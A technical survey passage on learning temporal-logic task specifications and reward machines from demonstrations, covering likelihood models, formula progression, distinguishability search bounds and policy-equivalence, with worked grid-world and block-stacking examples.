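When actions have random outcomes, some runs are more likely than others whatever the demonstrator wants. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore multiply exp(β · v) by the probability of each transition in the run, given the action taken. They choose β so that the model's success rate equals the demonstrator's rate s. With q again the random agent's success rate, the probability of a run becomes the probability that the random agent would produce it, multiplied by

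- s/q if the run satisfies φ, or
- (1 − s)/(1 − q) if it does not.

The random agent's probability of a given run is the same for every formula, so it cancels when the learner compares candidates. The dynamics then affect the comparison only through q, which is why the score favors formulas that are hard to satisfy by accident.

Fitting β this way creates a new ambiguity. A demonstrator who satisfies φ at rate s satisfies ¬φ at rate 1 − s, and the two formulas explain the data equally well, with β positive for one and negative for the other. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as the random agent, so a candidate scores zero when s is below q.

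In a test on the recharging task, the robot already had the rules to recharge and avoid lava, and had to learn the rule about drying off from five demonstrations. The method picked exactly that rule out of 930 candidates.

The score can also strongly favour a formula that the demonstrations do not support. If several candidates fit the same demonstrations and each implies the next, the strictest one scores at least as high as the others. In the nine-square grid with runs of four moves, the random agent satisfies F g with probability 41/256 and F g ∧ G ¬n with probability 37/256. Each trip through the corridor therefore favours the stricter formula by a factor of 41/37, or about 1.11. After 50 trips the factor is about 170. A demonstrator that always takes the shortest route would make the same trips without the hazard rule, so in that case the apparent evidence comes entirely from assuming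 the wrong kind of demonstrator.

### What accidental slips reveal

A slip can take a demonstrator to a place that an optimal plan would never visit, and the recovery may then reveal part of the task. Suppose the start square of the nine-square grid is slippery, and one attempt in ten to move right lands the agent in the side square below. From there, the agent can reach the goal in three moves by crossing the hazard. Going back through the start also takes three moves if the agent does not slip again, but about 3.2 on average. A demonstrator who minimises the expected number of moves will cross the hazard if the task is F g, and go back if the task also requires avoiding n.

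A single slip is enough to separate two formulas that perfect runs would never separate. The slip enlarges R but not L(E), since the agent could always have moved down on purpose. A learner who knew the demonstrator's whole policy, as in the work of Shehab and colleagues on reward machines, would not need to observe a slip to tell the formulas apart.

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* gives a similar example on an eight-by-eight grid, where wind sometimes pushes the agent down. The learner knows that the agent should avoid red tiles and try to reach a yellow one. The agent slips onto a blue tile, then visits a brown tile before heading for yellow. It could have gone directly to yellow, so the detour is surprising unless the task requires a visit to brown between blue and yellow. The method measures surprise as −ln of the demonstration's probability under a candidate task, and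 looks for simple tasks that make this value small. Without the slip, the agent might never have touched blue, and the learner would not have inferred the rule.

Fahim and colleagues study errors in the recording, which are different from slips. A faulty sensor may record the agent as being on a blue tile when it is not. The agent then has no reason to react, and a learner who trusts the recording may conclude that blue tiles don't matter.

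To learn from slips, the model has to treat them as accidents. The model of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues raises the probability of every successful run, including those that succeed by luck, as if the demonstrator could choose not to slip. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, correct this with a model in which each action depends only on what has happened so far. It works backwards from the end of the run:

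- A complete run has value θ if it satisfies φ and 0 if it does not, where θ plays the role of β.
- The value Q(h, a) of taking action a after history h is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The value V(h) of an unfinished run is ln Σₐ exp(Q(h, a)), a soft version of the maximum over actions.
- The demonstrator takes action a with probability exp(Q(h, a) − V(h)).

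Because of the averaging step, the demonstrator accounts for slips when planning and cannot assume they won't happen. The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of these action probabilities and the transition probabilities.

Under this model, even a failed run can reveal the task. In one example, an agent tries to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones, but the wind pushes it off course and it fails. With a slip probability of 1/32 and an assumed success rate of 90%, the causal model made the failed run more than three times as likely under the correct task as under "avoid red", "reach yellow" or "true". The earlier model ranked the correct task below both of its parts, and all three below "true".

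Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also tested six unlabelled demonstrations of the recharging task, one of which failed because the agent kept slipping. They scored each candidate by comparing its log-likelihood with that of random behaviour. The full task scored 27, and the task without the lava rule came second with 15, so the demonstrations were about 160,000 times as likely under the full task. The evidence for the lava rule depended on the rest of the formula. Adding it to "recharge" alone lowered the score from 5 to 4, while adding it to "recharge, but not while wet" raised the score from 15 to 27. A learner that tested one rule at a time could therefore have discarded the lava rule before testing it together with the rule about being wet.

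## How can one test whether two formulas are distinguishable, and how often are they not?

One feasible trace that satisfies only one of two formulas is enough to prove them distinguishable. Proving them equivalent relative to an environment is harder, because there are usually infinitely many feasible traces to rule out. A single search can still settle the question either way, because the past affects the rest of a run only through the current state of the environment and what each formula still requires.

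### Formula progression

One can track what a formula still requires by rewriting it after every step. Roy and Huang write prog(φ, a) for the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy after step a. If the formula is F g and the step is {}, the rest of the trace must still satisfy F g. If the step is {g}, any continuation will do, so the formula becomes "true".

Each formula also has an end value, which is 1 if the formula is satisfied when the trace stops at that point and 0 if it is violated. The rules apply to formulas in which only single propositions are negated, and every formula has an equivalent of this kind.

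| Formula | What it becomes after step a | End value |
|---|---|---|
| p | true if p is in a, otherwise false | 0 |
| ¬p | false if p is in a, otherwise true | 1 |
| φ ∧ ψ | prog(φ, a) ∧ prog(ψ, a) | the smaller of the two |
| φ ∨ ψ | prog(φ, a) ∨ prog(ψ, a) | the larger of the two |
| X φ | φ ∧ F true | 0 |
| φ U ψ | prog(ψ, a) ∨ (prog(φ, a) ∧ (φ U ψ)) | 0 |
| F φ | prog(φ, a) ∨ F φ | 0 |
| G φ | prog(φ, a) ∧ G φ | 1 |

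Under the rule for U, either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the whole formula must still hold from the next step. In the rule for X, "F true" means that at least one more step follows. Without this condition, the one-step trace {} would wrongly satisfy X ¬g, since ¬g has end value 1.

In the taxi world, the formula F(p ∧ F g) stays the same after {}. After {p}, it becomes F g ∨ F(p ∧ F g), because a delivery alone would now be enough. After {g}, it becomes "true", which has end value 1, so the trace {} {p} {g} satisfies the formula.

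Roy and Huang prove by induction on the formula that a trace u followed by a trace w satisfies φ exactly when w satisfies the formula that φ becomes after u. This rewritten formula therefore contains everything about u needed to decide whether the whole trace satisfies φ, just as the state of an automaton does. In *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use progression to construct an automaton whose states are the rewritten formulas.

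### The search

Roy and Huang compare φ and ψ in an environment E by running a breadth-first search over triples (s, φ′, ψ′), where s is a state of E and φ′ and ψ′ are the two formulas as updated along the path to s.

1. Put the first triple in a queue. It consists of the start state s₀ and the two formulas after the step λ(s₀).
2. Take the oldest triple from the queue. If its two formulas have different end values, stop and return the trace that led to it.
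3. Otherwise, for every state s′ that an action can reach from s, rewrite both formulas using the step λ(s′). Add the resulting triple to the queue unless it has occurred before or its two formulas are identical.
4. Go back to step 2. If the queue is empty, φ and ψ are equivalent relative to E.

If an action has several possible outcomes, the search follows each one that has positive probability.

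A taxi world with three states is small enough to search by hand. The passenger is waiting, with label {}, riding, with label {p}, or delivered, with label {g}. The action "pick up" leads from waiting to riding, and "drop off" leads from riding to delivered. Otherwise, actions change nothing. The search compares F g with F(p ∧ F g).

| Trace so far | State | F g has become | F(p ∧ F g) has become | End values |
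|---|---|---|---|---|
| {} | waiting | F g | F(p ∧ F g) | 0 and 0 |
| {} {p} | riding | F g | F g ∨ F(p ∧ F g) | 0 and 0 |
| {} {p} {g} | delivered | true | true | 1 and 1 |

Dropping off while the passenger is waiting leads back to the first triple, and picking up while the passenger is riding leads back to the second. The third triple contains two identical formulas, so the search doesn't add it to the queue. Nothing is left to explore, which proves that the two formulas are equivalent relative to this environment.

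If the passenger could also walk to the destination, the environment would have a transition from waiting directly to delivered. The step {g} would turn F g into "true" but leave F(p ∧ F g) unchanged. The resulting formulas have end values 1 and 0, so the search would return the trace {} {g}.

### Why the search ends and why an empty queue is a proof

Apart from F true and its negation, progression only recombines parts of the original formula with ∧ and ∨. There are infinitely many ways to write such combinations, so the program has to simplify them. In the example, a second step {p} produces F g ∨ F g ∨ F(p ∧ F g), and the search would go on forever if it treated each such formula as new. Roy and Huang store each formula as a set of clauses with no redundant ones, which leaves finitely many possibilities. The environment also has finitely many states, so the search eventually runs out of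 new triples.

The search cannot miss a distinguishing trace. Suppose one exists, and some path produces it, with a triple after each step. The two formulas in the last triple have different end values, so they are not identical. Identical formulas remain identical whatever happens next, so the formulas in each earlier triple are not identical either. The search therefore never discards a triple on this path for having identical formulas. It may first reach one of these triples by a different trace, but the rest of the path can continue from there. Unless the search finds another distinguishing trace first, it reaches the last triple. Because it explores shorter traces before longer ones, the trace it returns is as short as possible.

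### How long can a shortest distinguishing trace be?

Suppose E has |S| states and deterministic automata for φ and ψ have m and n states. After each step of a trace, the environment and the two automata are in one of |S| · m · n possible combinations of states. If a distinguishing trace has more steps than this, some combination must occur twice, by the pigeonhole principle. Removing the steps after its first occurrence, up to and including the second, leaves a feasible trace because the environment is in the same state at both points. Both automata still finish in the same states, so the shorter trace also distinguishes φ from ψ. A shortest distinguishing trace therefore has at most |S| · m · n steps.

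The smallest automaton for F g has two states, and the one for F(p ∧ F g) has three. In Roy and Huang's version of Taxi, with 101 states, the limit is 101 · 2 · 3 = 606 steps.

When every action has a definite outcome, a result about automata gives a tighter limit. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011), in *Remarks on Separating Words*, note that if two deterministic automata with m and n states accept different languages, only one of them accepts some input of length at most m + n − 2. We can combine the environment with each formula's automaton and treat the actions as inputs. The combined automata have |S| · m and |S| · n states, so if any sequence of actions distinguishes the formulas, one of at most |S| · (m + n) − 2 actions does. For the taxi formulas, this limit is 503 actions.

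Xu and colleagues obtained a much larger bound for reward machines. Their Lemma 4 says that if two machines A₁ and A₂ disagree on some attainable label sequence, they disagree on one of length at most

2^|M| · (|A₁| + |A₂| + 2) − 1,

where |M| is the number of states of the MDP, and |A₁| and |A₂| are the sizes of the machines. With |M| = 101 and machines of two and three states, this is about 1.8 × 10³¹.

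The exponential factor comes from the way the proof represents the environment. Xu and colleagues turn the MDP into an automaton that reads only labels. This automaton is nondeterministic because different transitions from the same state can have the same label. The standard way to make it deterministic is to replace its states with sets of states, each containing every state the agent could be in given the labels so far. There are 2^|M| such sets. They are unnecessary here, because one path is enough to prove that two machines disagree, and we can record the actual state at each step of that path.

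The difference affects their convergence theorem, which assumes episodes of at least 2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1 steps, where A is the true machine. Their experiments used episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps. The cutting argument also applies to reward machines. Because the agent's hypothesis never has more states than A, the argument reduces the required length to |M| · |A|² steps.

### What does the search cost?

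The limit of |S| · m · n grows linearly with the size of the environment, but m and n can be doubly exponential in the length of the formulas. Progression doesn't remove this worst case. For a formula with k temporal subformulas, Xiao and colleagues bound the number of different rewritten formulas by 2^(2^k), the number of Boolean functions of k variables.

The problem needs less memory than these figures suggest. To test whether φ and ψ are equivalent relative to E, one checks that every finite run of E satisfies φ ↔ ψ. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that checking an LTLf formula on all finite runs of a system is PSPACE-complete, so memory need only grow polynomially with the formula, although time may grow exponentially. The negated formula has a nondeterministic automaton of only singly exponential size, and a checker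 can save memory by generating the automaton's states as needed instead of storing them all.

Translating whole formulas into automata often works in practice too. The benchmark in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* had 1,145 problems, each joining 2 to 50 formulas with "and". Building the automata exceeded the 300-second limit in only 30 of them.

Roy and Huang compared the two approaches on arbitrary traces. Their program first tries a pool of up to 5,000 short traces and starts a full search only if none distinguishes the formulas. Replacing progression with complete automata led to the same queries and the same final formulas in all 100 runs, and took at most 13% longer. In most comparisons, a trace from the pool distinguished the formulas, so the full search made little difference to the total time.

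### How often do formulas turn out to be indistinguishable?

Roy and Huang tested their learner on 36 target formulas. Twenty used three propositions and arbitrary traces. The other 16 used only feasible traces: seven in Office world, three in Taxi, and six in the two DoorKey layouts. They ran the learner five times on each target with different random seeds, which gave 100 runs on arbitrary traces and 80 on feasible traces.

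Each run started with ten random traces, which a simulated teacher labelled by evaluating the target formula. The candidates were all formulas up to one size larger than the target, with a limit on how deeply temporal operators could be nested. Under the exhaustive rule, the learner kept comparing its hypothesis with other candidates until no remaining candidate was distinguishable from it. Roy and Huang then checked each result with a complete product search.

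| Exhaustive rule | Arbitrary traces | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in the target's equivalence class | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that returned the target formula itself | 85 of 100 | 30 of 80 |
| Rivals per run dropped as equivalent | 12 to 20 | 296 to 310 |
| Mean number of labelled traces, including the initial ones | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Largest number of labelled traces in a run | 32 | 21 |

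The ranges for dropped rivals cover four orders in which the learner compared them. The query counts are for the order starting with the smallest formulas, and the other orders changed the mean by at most 3%.

On arbitrary traces, the 15 runs that did not return the target returned a logically equivalent formula. In environments, 50 runs returned another formula, which could differ in meaning from the target, as F g and F(p ∧ F g) do in Taxi.

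Some of the 300 or so dropped rivals are rewordings of one another, so they represent fewer distinct meanings. The targets used with arbitrary traces also differ from those used in environments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the environment. But the learner found many more equivalent rivals in environments even though it generated far fewer formulas there, an average of 57,000 per run compared with 916,000 on arbitrary traces. This suggests that the environments were responsible for most of the equivalent rivals.

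These rivals use up no queries, but they can make a less thorough learner stop too early. Under a second rule, the learner compared its hypothesis with only three rivals at a time and stopped if none of the three led to a query. It identified the target's class in 40 to 64 of the 80 environment runs, depending on the order of the rivals. In Office world, with the smallest formulas first, it succeeded in only 5 of 35 runs. Every failed run stopped while distinguishable candidates remained. In the environment runs, the best order started with rivals whose distinguishing trace would divide the remaining candidates most evenly and ended with rivals that had no short distinguishing trace.

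In further runs, the simulated teacher gave hints, for example that something required was missing. When the learner used correct hints of this type to restrict the candidates, the mean number of labelled traces in environments fell from 12.5 to 10.5. Incorrect hints reduced the exhaustive rule's success to 43 of 80 runs, because the learner widened its search only if no candidate in the restricted set fitted the labels. When the learner used the same incorrect hints only to order the rivals, they caused no failures.

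In one failure on arbitrary traces, the target was G F a, the teacher gave the incorrect hint F a, and the learner returned F G a. F G a differs from the target only on the empty trace, so the result would have counted as a success in any environment.

The results do not show how common this ambiguity is in real tasks. Roy and Huang chose the 16 environment targets themselves, and several contain clauses that the environment makes redundant. The teacher made no mistakes, unlike a person labelling traces. The targets had at most seven symbols, and Roy and Huang gave the learner each target's size to within one. When they raised the size limit to nine for one target, the program generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 GB of memory. The environments were deterministic, with 62 to 154 states, and the learner had a complete model of each.

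### Why are random tests not a substitute?

Without such a model, a learner might compare its formula's results with the teacher's labels on random runs. If the formula matches the labels on all P independent runs, then with confidence 1 − δ it disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/P of runs from the same distribution. At 95% confidence, this limit is 5% for 60 runs and 1% for 300.

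Roy and Huang applied this test to the hypotheses from the runs that compared only three rivals at a time. On arbitrary traces, 44 of these hypotheses were wrong, and 60 tests exposed all of them. In environments, 135 were wrong. Random runs exposed 3 of them within 60 tests and 21 within 300. Within those 300 tests, they exposed all 15 wrong hypotheses in DoorKey, but only 6 of the 105 in Office world and none of the 15 in Taxi.

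The undetected hypotheses disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of 20,000 random runs, so the statistical guarantee was correct, but it does not imply equivalence. At a disagreement rate of 0.2%, 300 tests have a 45% chance of finding an error, and a 95% chance takes about 1,500 tests. Lower rates require even more.

Random runs are poor tests of these formulas because they rarely get far enough into the task. The runs averaged ten actions, and a taxi that moves at random for ten actions will seldom pick up and deliver a passenger. Only traces of 14 to 26 steps could refute some of the incorrect hints that Roy and Huang considered for the environments. The product search finds such traces because it tries every action from every new triple, including triples that a random agent is unlikely to reach.

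It is also hard to tell how much a set of random runs has missed. *Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models* points out that estimating the coverage of random walks generally requires a complex analysis of the whole model. If that analysis is feasible, the product search may be feasible too.

A finite set of tests can guarantee that a software component matches its specification, but only with an assumption about the component's size. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) notes that for any finite set of tests, one can construct a machine that passes them all and still differs from the intended one. The W-method, which *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes, assumes that the tested machine has no more states than its specification. Under that assumption, only an equivalent machine can pass the method's polynomial-size set of tests.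 Likewise, a limit on the number of environment states makes a finite set of tests enough to determine whether two known formulas are distinguishable. If every action has a definite outcome, running all sequences of up to |S| · (m + n) − 2 actions would settle the question, although there would usually be far too many to run.

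## What can be recovered when the task is a reward machine and the policy is observed?

A teacher's label depends only on whether a run was acceptable, while a demonstrator's actions also depend on what remains to be done, so they carry information about the task even partway through a run. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, the published version of their paper on the patrolling agent, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) determined how much a learner can recover from those actions when the task is a reward machine. The learner knows the environment and the label of each state, but it sees neither the rewards nor the machine's current state, which Shehab and colleagues call a node to distinguish it from an environment state.

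### The prefix tree policy

The demonstrator knows the current state s and node u, and maximises an expected discounted sum. Each step contributes its reward plus λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σₐ π(a | s, u) ln π(a | s, u), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. This objective has exactly one optimal policy, which favours valuable actions but gives every action a positive probability. Unlimited demonstrations will therefore include every feasible trace, and the only remaining ambiguity is between tasks with the same optimal policy.

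Since the learner cannot see u, it has to describe the demonstrator's behaviour in terms of what it can see. Let σ be the sequence of labels so far, and let δ(σ) be the node that the machine reaches after reading σ. The prefix tree policy is

π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δ(σ)),

defined for every attainable label sequence σ and every state s in which such a sequence can end. In the patrol task, the action probabilities in a cell of room A differ between the histories A and A B A, because the agent has already visited B in the second. The learner has to work out what kind of memory would produce such differences.

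### Policy-equivalence

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent with respect to a labelled environment if their optimal policies give the same prefix tree policy. No learner can distinguish such machines by watching the demonstrator. The probability of any recording is a product of the environment's transition probabilities and the action probabilities in the prefix tree policy, so policy-equivalent machines give every possible recording the same probability.

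A machine's policy-equivalence class always includes copies of it with renamed nodes, machines that differ from it only on unattainable label sequences, and machines whose rewards differ in ways that don't change the policy. For example, adding 5 to every reward in the patrol task adds 50 to the value of every run when γ = 0.9, so it changes no decision. For single-node machines, policy-equivalence reduces to the relation of the same name in inverse reinforcement learning.

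An agent that sees its rewards, as in the work of Xu and colleagues, can distinguish some of these machines, so a learner who sees only actions is left with larger classes of machines it cannot tell apart.

### From action probabilities to a machine

If the demonstrator's action probabilities in the same state differ after two histories σ and σ′, the histories must lead to different nodes, because the policy depends only on the state and the node. The method relies on this inference. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example. In the patrol task, A and A B A form a negative example.

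Two histories followed by the same behaviour, however, may lead to the same node or to two nodes with the same policy. The data can therefore show that two histories lead to different nodes, but never that they lead to the same one. The learner merges histories only because the number of nodes is limited.

The rest is a search for a machine that respects every negative example:

1. For n nodes, create a Boolean variable for each combination of node i, label k and node j, which is true if label k takes the machine from i to j.
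2. Require exactly one destination for each node and label.
3. For each negative example, require that the paths for σ and σ′ from the start node end at different nodes.
4. Give these constraints to a satisfiability solver, and keep a machine with the fewest nodes that satisfies them.
5. Find rewards, one for each node and label, that make the observed behaviour optimal.

By step 5, the behaviour at each node and state is already fixed. The learner copies the action probabilities it observed after any history leading there, and step 3 ensures that these are the same for every such history. The remaining problem is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on pairs of state and node, except that the reward may depend only on the node and the next label.

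Shehab and colleagues usually assume that a label that takes the machine into a node also keeps it there. A history such as A A A B then leads to the same node as A B, so the solver can ignore repetitions. For the patrol task, this reduced the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from 7 seconds to 0.8. The assumption suits tasks in which the length of each stage doesn't matter, but it would exclude a task that counts steps, such as stopping a car at an intersection for exactly one time unit.

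### How long do the histories have to be?

The full prefix tree policy covers infinitely many histories, but Shehab and colleagues prove that a finite part of it is enough. If the true machine has at most u_max nodes and the learner knows the policy after every history of up to |S| · u_max² labels, the algorithm returns a machine policy-equivalent to the true one.

The proof removes cycles, much like the argument that bounds the length of a shortest distinguishing trace. Suppose a learned machine satisfies every constraint up to this length but violates a longer one. Then two histories end in the same state and at the same node of the learned machine, but the demonstrator behaves differently after them. The environment, the true machine and the learned machine, run side by side, have at most |S| · u_max² combined states, so any longer history contains a cycle that we can cut out.

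After enough cuts, both histories are within the limit. Each still ends in the same state, true node and learned node as before. Because the true node is unchanged, so is the demonstrator's behaviour, and the shortened histories are still a negative example. But they also still share a learned node, so the learned machine violates a constraint it was supposed to satisfy.

Much shorter histories can be enough. The true machine satisfies every constraint, so it is among the solutions whenever the solver searches for machines of that size. If all the solutions are the same machine with its states renamed, that machine must be the true one, apart from its rewards, and the learner can stop.

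| Task | States | Sufficient length by the theorem | Length used | Negative examples | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 6, all renamings of the true machine |
| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | the true machine, up to renaming |
| Stack blocks in three configurations | 60 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 2, both renamings of the true machine |
| Stack blocks, avoid one configuration | 60 | 960 | 8 | 24,763 | more than 1,000 |

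For the patrol task, each of the 16 pairs of node and label has four possible destinations, which gives about 4.3 billion possible transition functions. The solver found six that satisfied the constraints. With the start node fixed, the other three nodes can be named in 3! = 6 ways, so all six solutions describe the same machine.

The hallway version has fewer states but needs longer histories. Its three-by-three grid has hallway cells, labelled H, between the rooms. The hallway has no effect on the task, but the agent has to cross it, so the shortest history that reaches the last node is A H B H C instead of A B C. The history length a learner needs therefore depends on how quickly the demonstrator can move through the stages of the task in that environment, as well as on the number of states.

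### Two endings that look the same

In the block-stacking tasks, a robot moves three coloured blocks among three piles, one at a time. Each of the 60 arrangements is a state. Four arrangements are labelled a, b, c and d, and the others share the label I, for intermediate. In the first task, the robot earns a reward of 1 for building a, then b, then c. The algorithm recovered the reward machine for this task.

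The second task is to build a and then b without passing through d. The true machine has four nodes. It starts in u₀, moves to u₁ at a, then to u₂ at b. In u₂ the robot earns 1 at every step forever. If the robot builds d before finishing, it earns 0.2 once and the machine moves to u₃, where the robot earns nothing forever.

Nothing the robot does in u₂ or u₃ affects its reward, so only the entropy term matters, and the optimal policy chooses all actions with equal probability. Permanent success and permanent failure therefore lead to the same behaviour, just as a demonstrator acts randomly both when a formula is true of every trace and when it is true of none. The history a I b ends in success and a I d b ends in failure, but an observer cannot distinguish them by what the robot does next.

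With four nodes allowed, the solver found more than 1,000 reward machines. The solver can send b and d to the same node or to two different nodes, all with random behaviour, and the machine can later move between those nodes without any visible effect. Longer histories would not remove this freedom, because the behaviour is the same at every length.

With three nodes allowed, only one machine remained up to renaming. It merges the two endings:

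| Node | Label | Next node, true machine | Reward, true machine | Next node, three-node machine | Reward, three-node machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | a | u₁ | 0 | u₁ | 12.35 |
| u₀ | d | u₃ | 0.2 | u₂ | 6.57 |
| u₀ | other | u₀ | 0 | u₀ | 6.44 |
| u₁ | b | u₂ | 0 | u₂ | 8.6 |
| u₁ | d | u₃ | 0.2 | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ | other | u₁ | 0 | u₁ | 5.79 |
| u₂ | any | u₂ | 1 | u₂ | 6.45 |
| u₃ | any | u₃ | 0 | none | none |

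The three-node machine still gives the robot a reason to avoid d. In the true machine, building b from u₁ is worth 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9, because the rewards begin one step later, while d is worth 0.2, so the advantage of b is 8.8. In the three-node machine, the future is the same after b and after d, so the whole advantage must come from the immediate rewards, which differ by 8.6. The smaller machine therefore replaces a lasting difference in reward between success and failure with a one-time difference when either occurs.

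The smaller machine no longer records whether a run succeeded or failed. It reaches u₂ after both a I b and a I d b, and then gives a reward of 6.45 per step in either case. The total reward for a whole run still favours success, but an engineer who took u₂ to mean "task complete", for instance to decide when to start the next job, would accept runs that had failed.

The individual rewards are also a poor guide to the original task. The fitted machine gives a reward of 6.44 for making no progress in u₀, where the original gives none, and a slightly higher reward for building d there. It matches the original only in how it compares whole plans.

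The preference for the smallest machine removes u₃, much as a preference for short formulas selects F g over F(p ∧ F g) in the taxi world. This preference makes the answer unique, but it is not evidence that the true task treats the endings alike. If the robot had been rewarded after success only for leaving the finished stack alone, it would have stayed still in u₂ and moved at random in u₃. Those two behaviours in the same state would have been a negative example, and no three-node machine would have fitted.

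### Working from demonstrations

The theorem assumes exact action probabilities. Shehab and colleagues extend the method to finite sets of demonstrations by counting how often the demonstrator took each action in each state after each history. Two histories with the same true policy will usually have slightly different counts, so the learner needs a threshold for treating a difference as real. Some negative examples will still be false, and a few false ones can leave the solver with no solution. Shehab and colleagues therefore also use a solver that weights each constraint and maximizes the total weight of the constraints it satisfies.

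The researchers tested this on a simulated two-link robot arm that had to reach three targets in order. With a million runs, between 1.4% and 1.9% of the negative examples were false, depending on the threshold. The ordinary solver found no machine, while the weighted solver found two, up to renaming. The same two remained when the researchers used the true machine to remove the false examples.

Too few demonstrations have a different effect, which is to leave real distinctions undetected. For the task of stacking a, b and c, the number of solutions fell as the number of 20-step runs grew:

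| Runs | Solutions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 12 |
| 5,000 to 100,000 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 |

The four solutions were two machines, each with two ways of naming its states. The two machines differ when a robot has built a and then b, and passes through a again on its way to c. In the true machine the robot can continue to c, while in the other it has to build b again. It took somewhere between 100,000 and a million runs to identify the true machine from the demonstrator's behaviour after such a detour.

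For a three-node version of the avoidance task, two machines were still consistent with the data after a million runs. The wrong one stays in u₁ when the robot passes through the forbidden configuration. A run in which the robot later returned to the first target configuration could have ruled this machine out. But the robot moves at random after entering the forbidden configuration, so it rarely returns to that target within 20 steps. Enough data would remove this ambiguity, unlike the merging of success and failure.

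Shehab and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of thirsty mice looking for water in a dark maze with 127 locations. The fit was weak, with a distance of 2.66 between the observed policy and the one implied by the learned machine, compared with 2.97 for a uniformly random policy. Allowing a third node gave a distance of 2.71. Real animals need not maximise reward plus entropy, and about 92% of the action probabilities in the estimated policy were zero because the mice never tried many of the options. The algorithm runs on such data, but the experiment gives little reason to trust the task it infers.

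### When the labels are unknown as well

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, the learner also has to infer the labelling function L. The prefix tree policy gives way to a history policy, which contains the action probabilities after each sequence of states τ:

π_h(a | s, τ) = π(a | s, δ(L(τ))).

Policy-equivalence now applies to pairs of a machine and a labelling function, and two pairs are equivalent if they give the same history policy. The demonstrator's behaviour is the same as before, but the learner can explain it in more ways. A cell's label affects behaviour only by determining which node the machine moves to from each node when the agent enters that cell, so the names of the labels are arbitrary. Two labels that have the same effect at every node cannot be distinguished from a single label. For example, if a warehouse had carpeted and tiled floors and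 the task ignored the difference, no demonstration could reveal that an engineer had given them separate labels.

The solver gets additional variables for the label of each state, and the negative examples become pairs of state sequences. The sufficient length is still |S| · u_max², since the proof already tracks the state at every step.

In the patrol task with hidden labels, histories of up to nine states were enough to recover the machine and to group the 16 cells into the correct rooms. With the label of the first cell fixed, the solver found 36 solutions, one for each combination of six ways to name the nodes and six ways to name the labels. In a second task, a robot had to travel back and forth between a pickup cell and a drop-off cell while avoiding a danger zone. The solver found 12 solutions, all renamings of the truth, and correctly separated the pickup, the drop-off, the danger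 zone and the remaining cells into four groups.

The drawback is the number of histories. At length nine, the patrol task had 382,000 state sequences and 414 million negative examples, which took up almost 25 GB. The experiment used a random sample of 5,000 for each final state. Most longer histories are also redundant, because a longer history cannot produce a new constraint if its extra steps leave the true machine at the same node.

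The active version therefore starts with short histories and extends only selected ones. The learner samples machines that still fit and looks for two histories that end in the same state and that about half of the sampled machines send to the same node. It then queries the demonstrator's action probabilities after each history. If the probabilities differ, every machine that sends both histories to the same node is wrong, which removes about half of the sample. If they are the same, the learner gains nothing, because the demonstrator can act the same way at different nodes. In Roy and Huang's method, by contrast, either answer from the teacher rules out a candidate.

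For the patrol task, the search began at length six with 1,152 solutions and queried 250 pairs at each further length. With samples of 200 machines, 29 of 30 trials reached the correct 36 solutions by length 13, and with samples of 100, 25 did. Querying random pairs left 378 solutions on average. The active search stored 292,000 negative examples in 0.15 GB and took about an hour, half as long as the exhaustive method.

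The difference was larger in the warehouse. More than 150,000 solutions fitted the histories of length three, and the search kept 10,000 of them. With samples of 100 machines, all 15 trials found the correct solutions by length 12, while random pairs produced no useful constraint even at length 20.

The experiments assume that the learner can query the demonstrator's exact action probabilities after any history it chooses, including histories the demonstrator would seldom produce. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* suggests estimating these probabilities from recorded runs, but leaves that for later work. The search stops only when all remaining solutions are renamings of each other, so it would never stop on the avoidance task with four nodes, where the complete policy still fits many different machines. The paper proposes stopping as soon as all candidates are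 policy-equivalent, which would require an efficient test for policy-equivalence inside the search.

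## How does this ambiguity compare with that of reward functions?

Observed behaviour does not determine a reward function uniquely either. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to two sources. The first is the choice of units. In their setting, a reward function assigns a number to arriving in each state. Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes an optimal policy, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are behaviourally equivalent. Conversely, Amin and Singh prove that if two non-constant reward functions are behaviourally equivalent, rescaling each to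 run from 0 to 1 makes them identical.

They call this representational unidentifiability and also apply the term to constant reward functions. Every policy is optimal for an agent that gets the same reward everywhere, so no behaviour in any environment can rule out a constant reward.

The other source of ambiguity is the environment in which the learner watched the agent. Two reward functions may lead to the same behaviour there but different behaviour elsewhere. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability. Observing the agent in other environments can reduce it.

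The same division applies to formulas. F g and true U g express the same condition, so no environment can separate them. F g and F(p ∧ F g) express different conditions, but they agree on every run a taxi can produce. The formula "true" resembles a constant reward because every successful run satisfies it, but a teacher can refute it by labelling a single run unacceptable.

### Data sources as partitions

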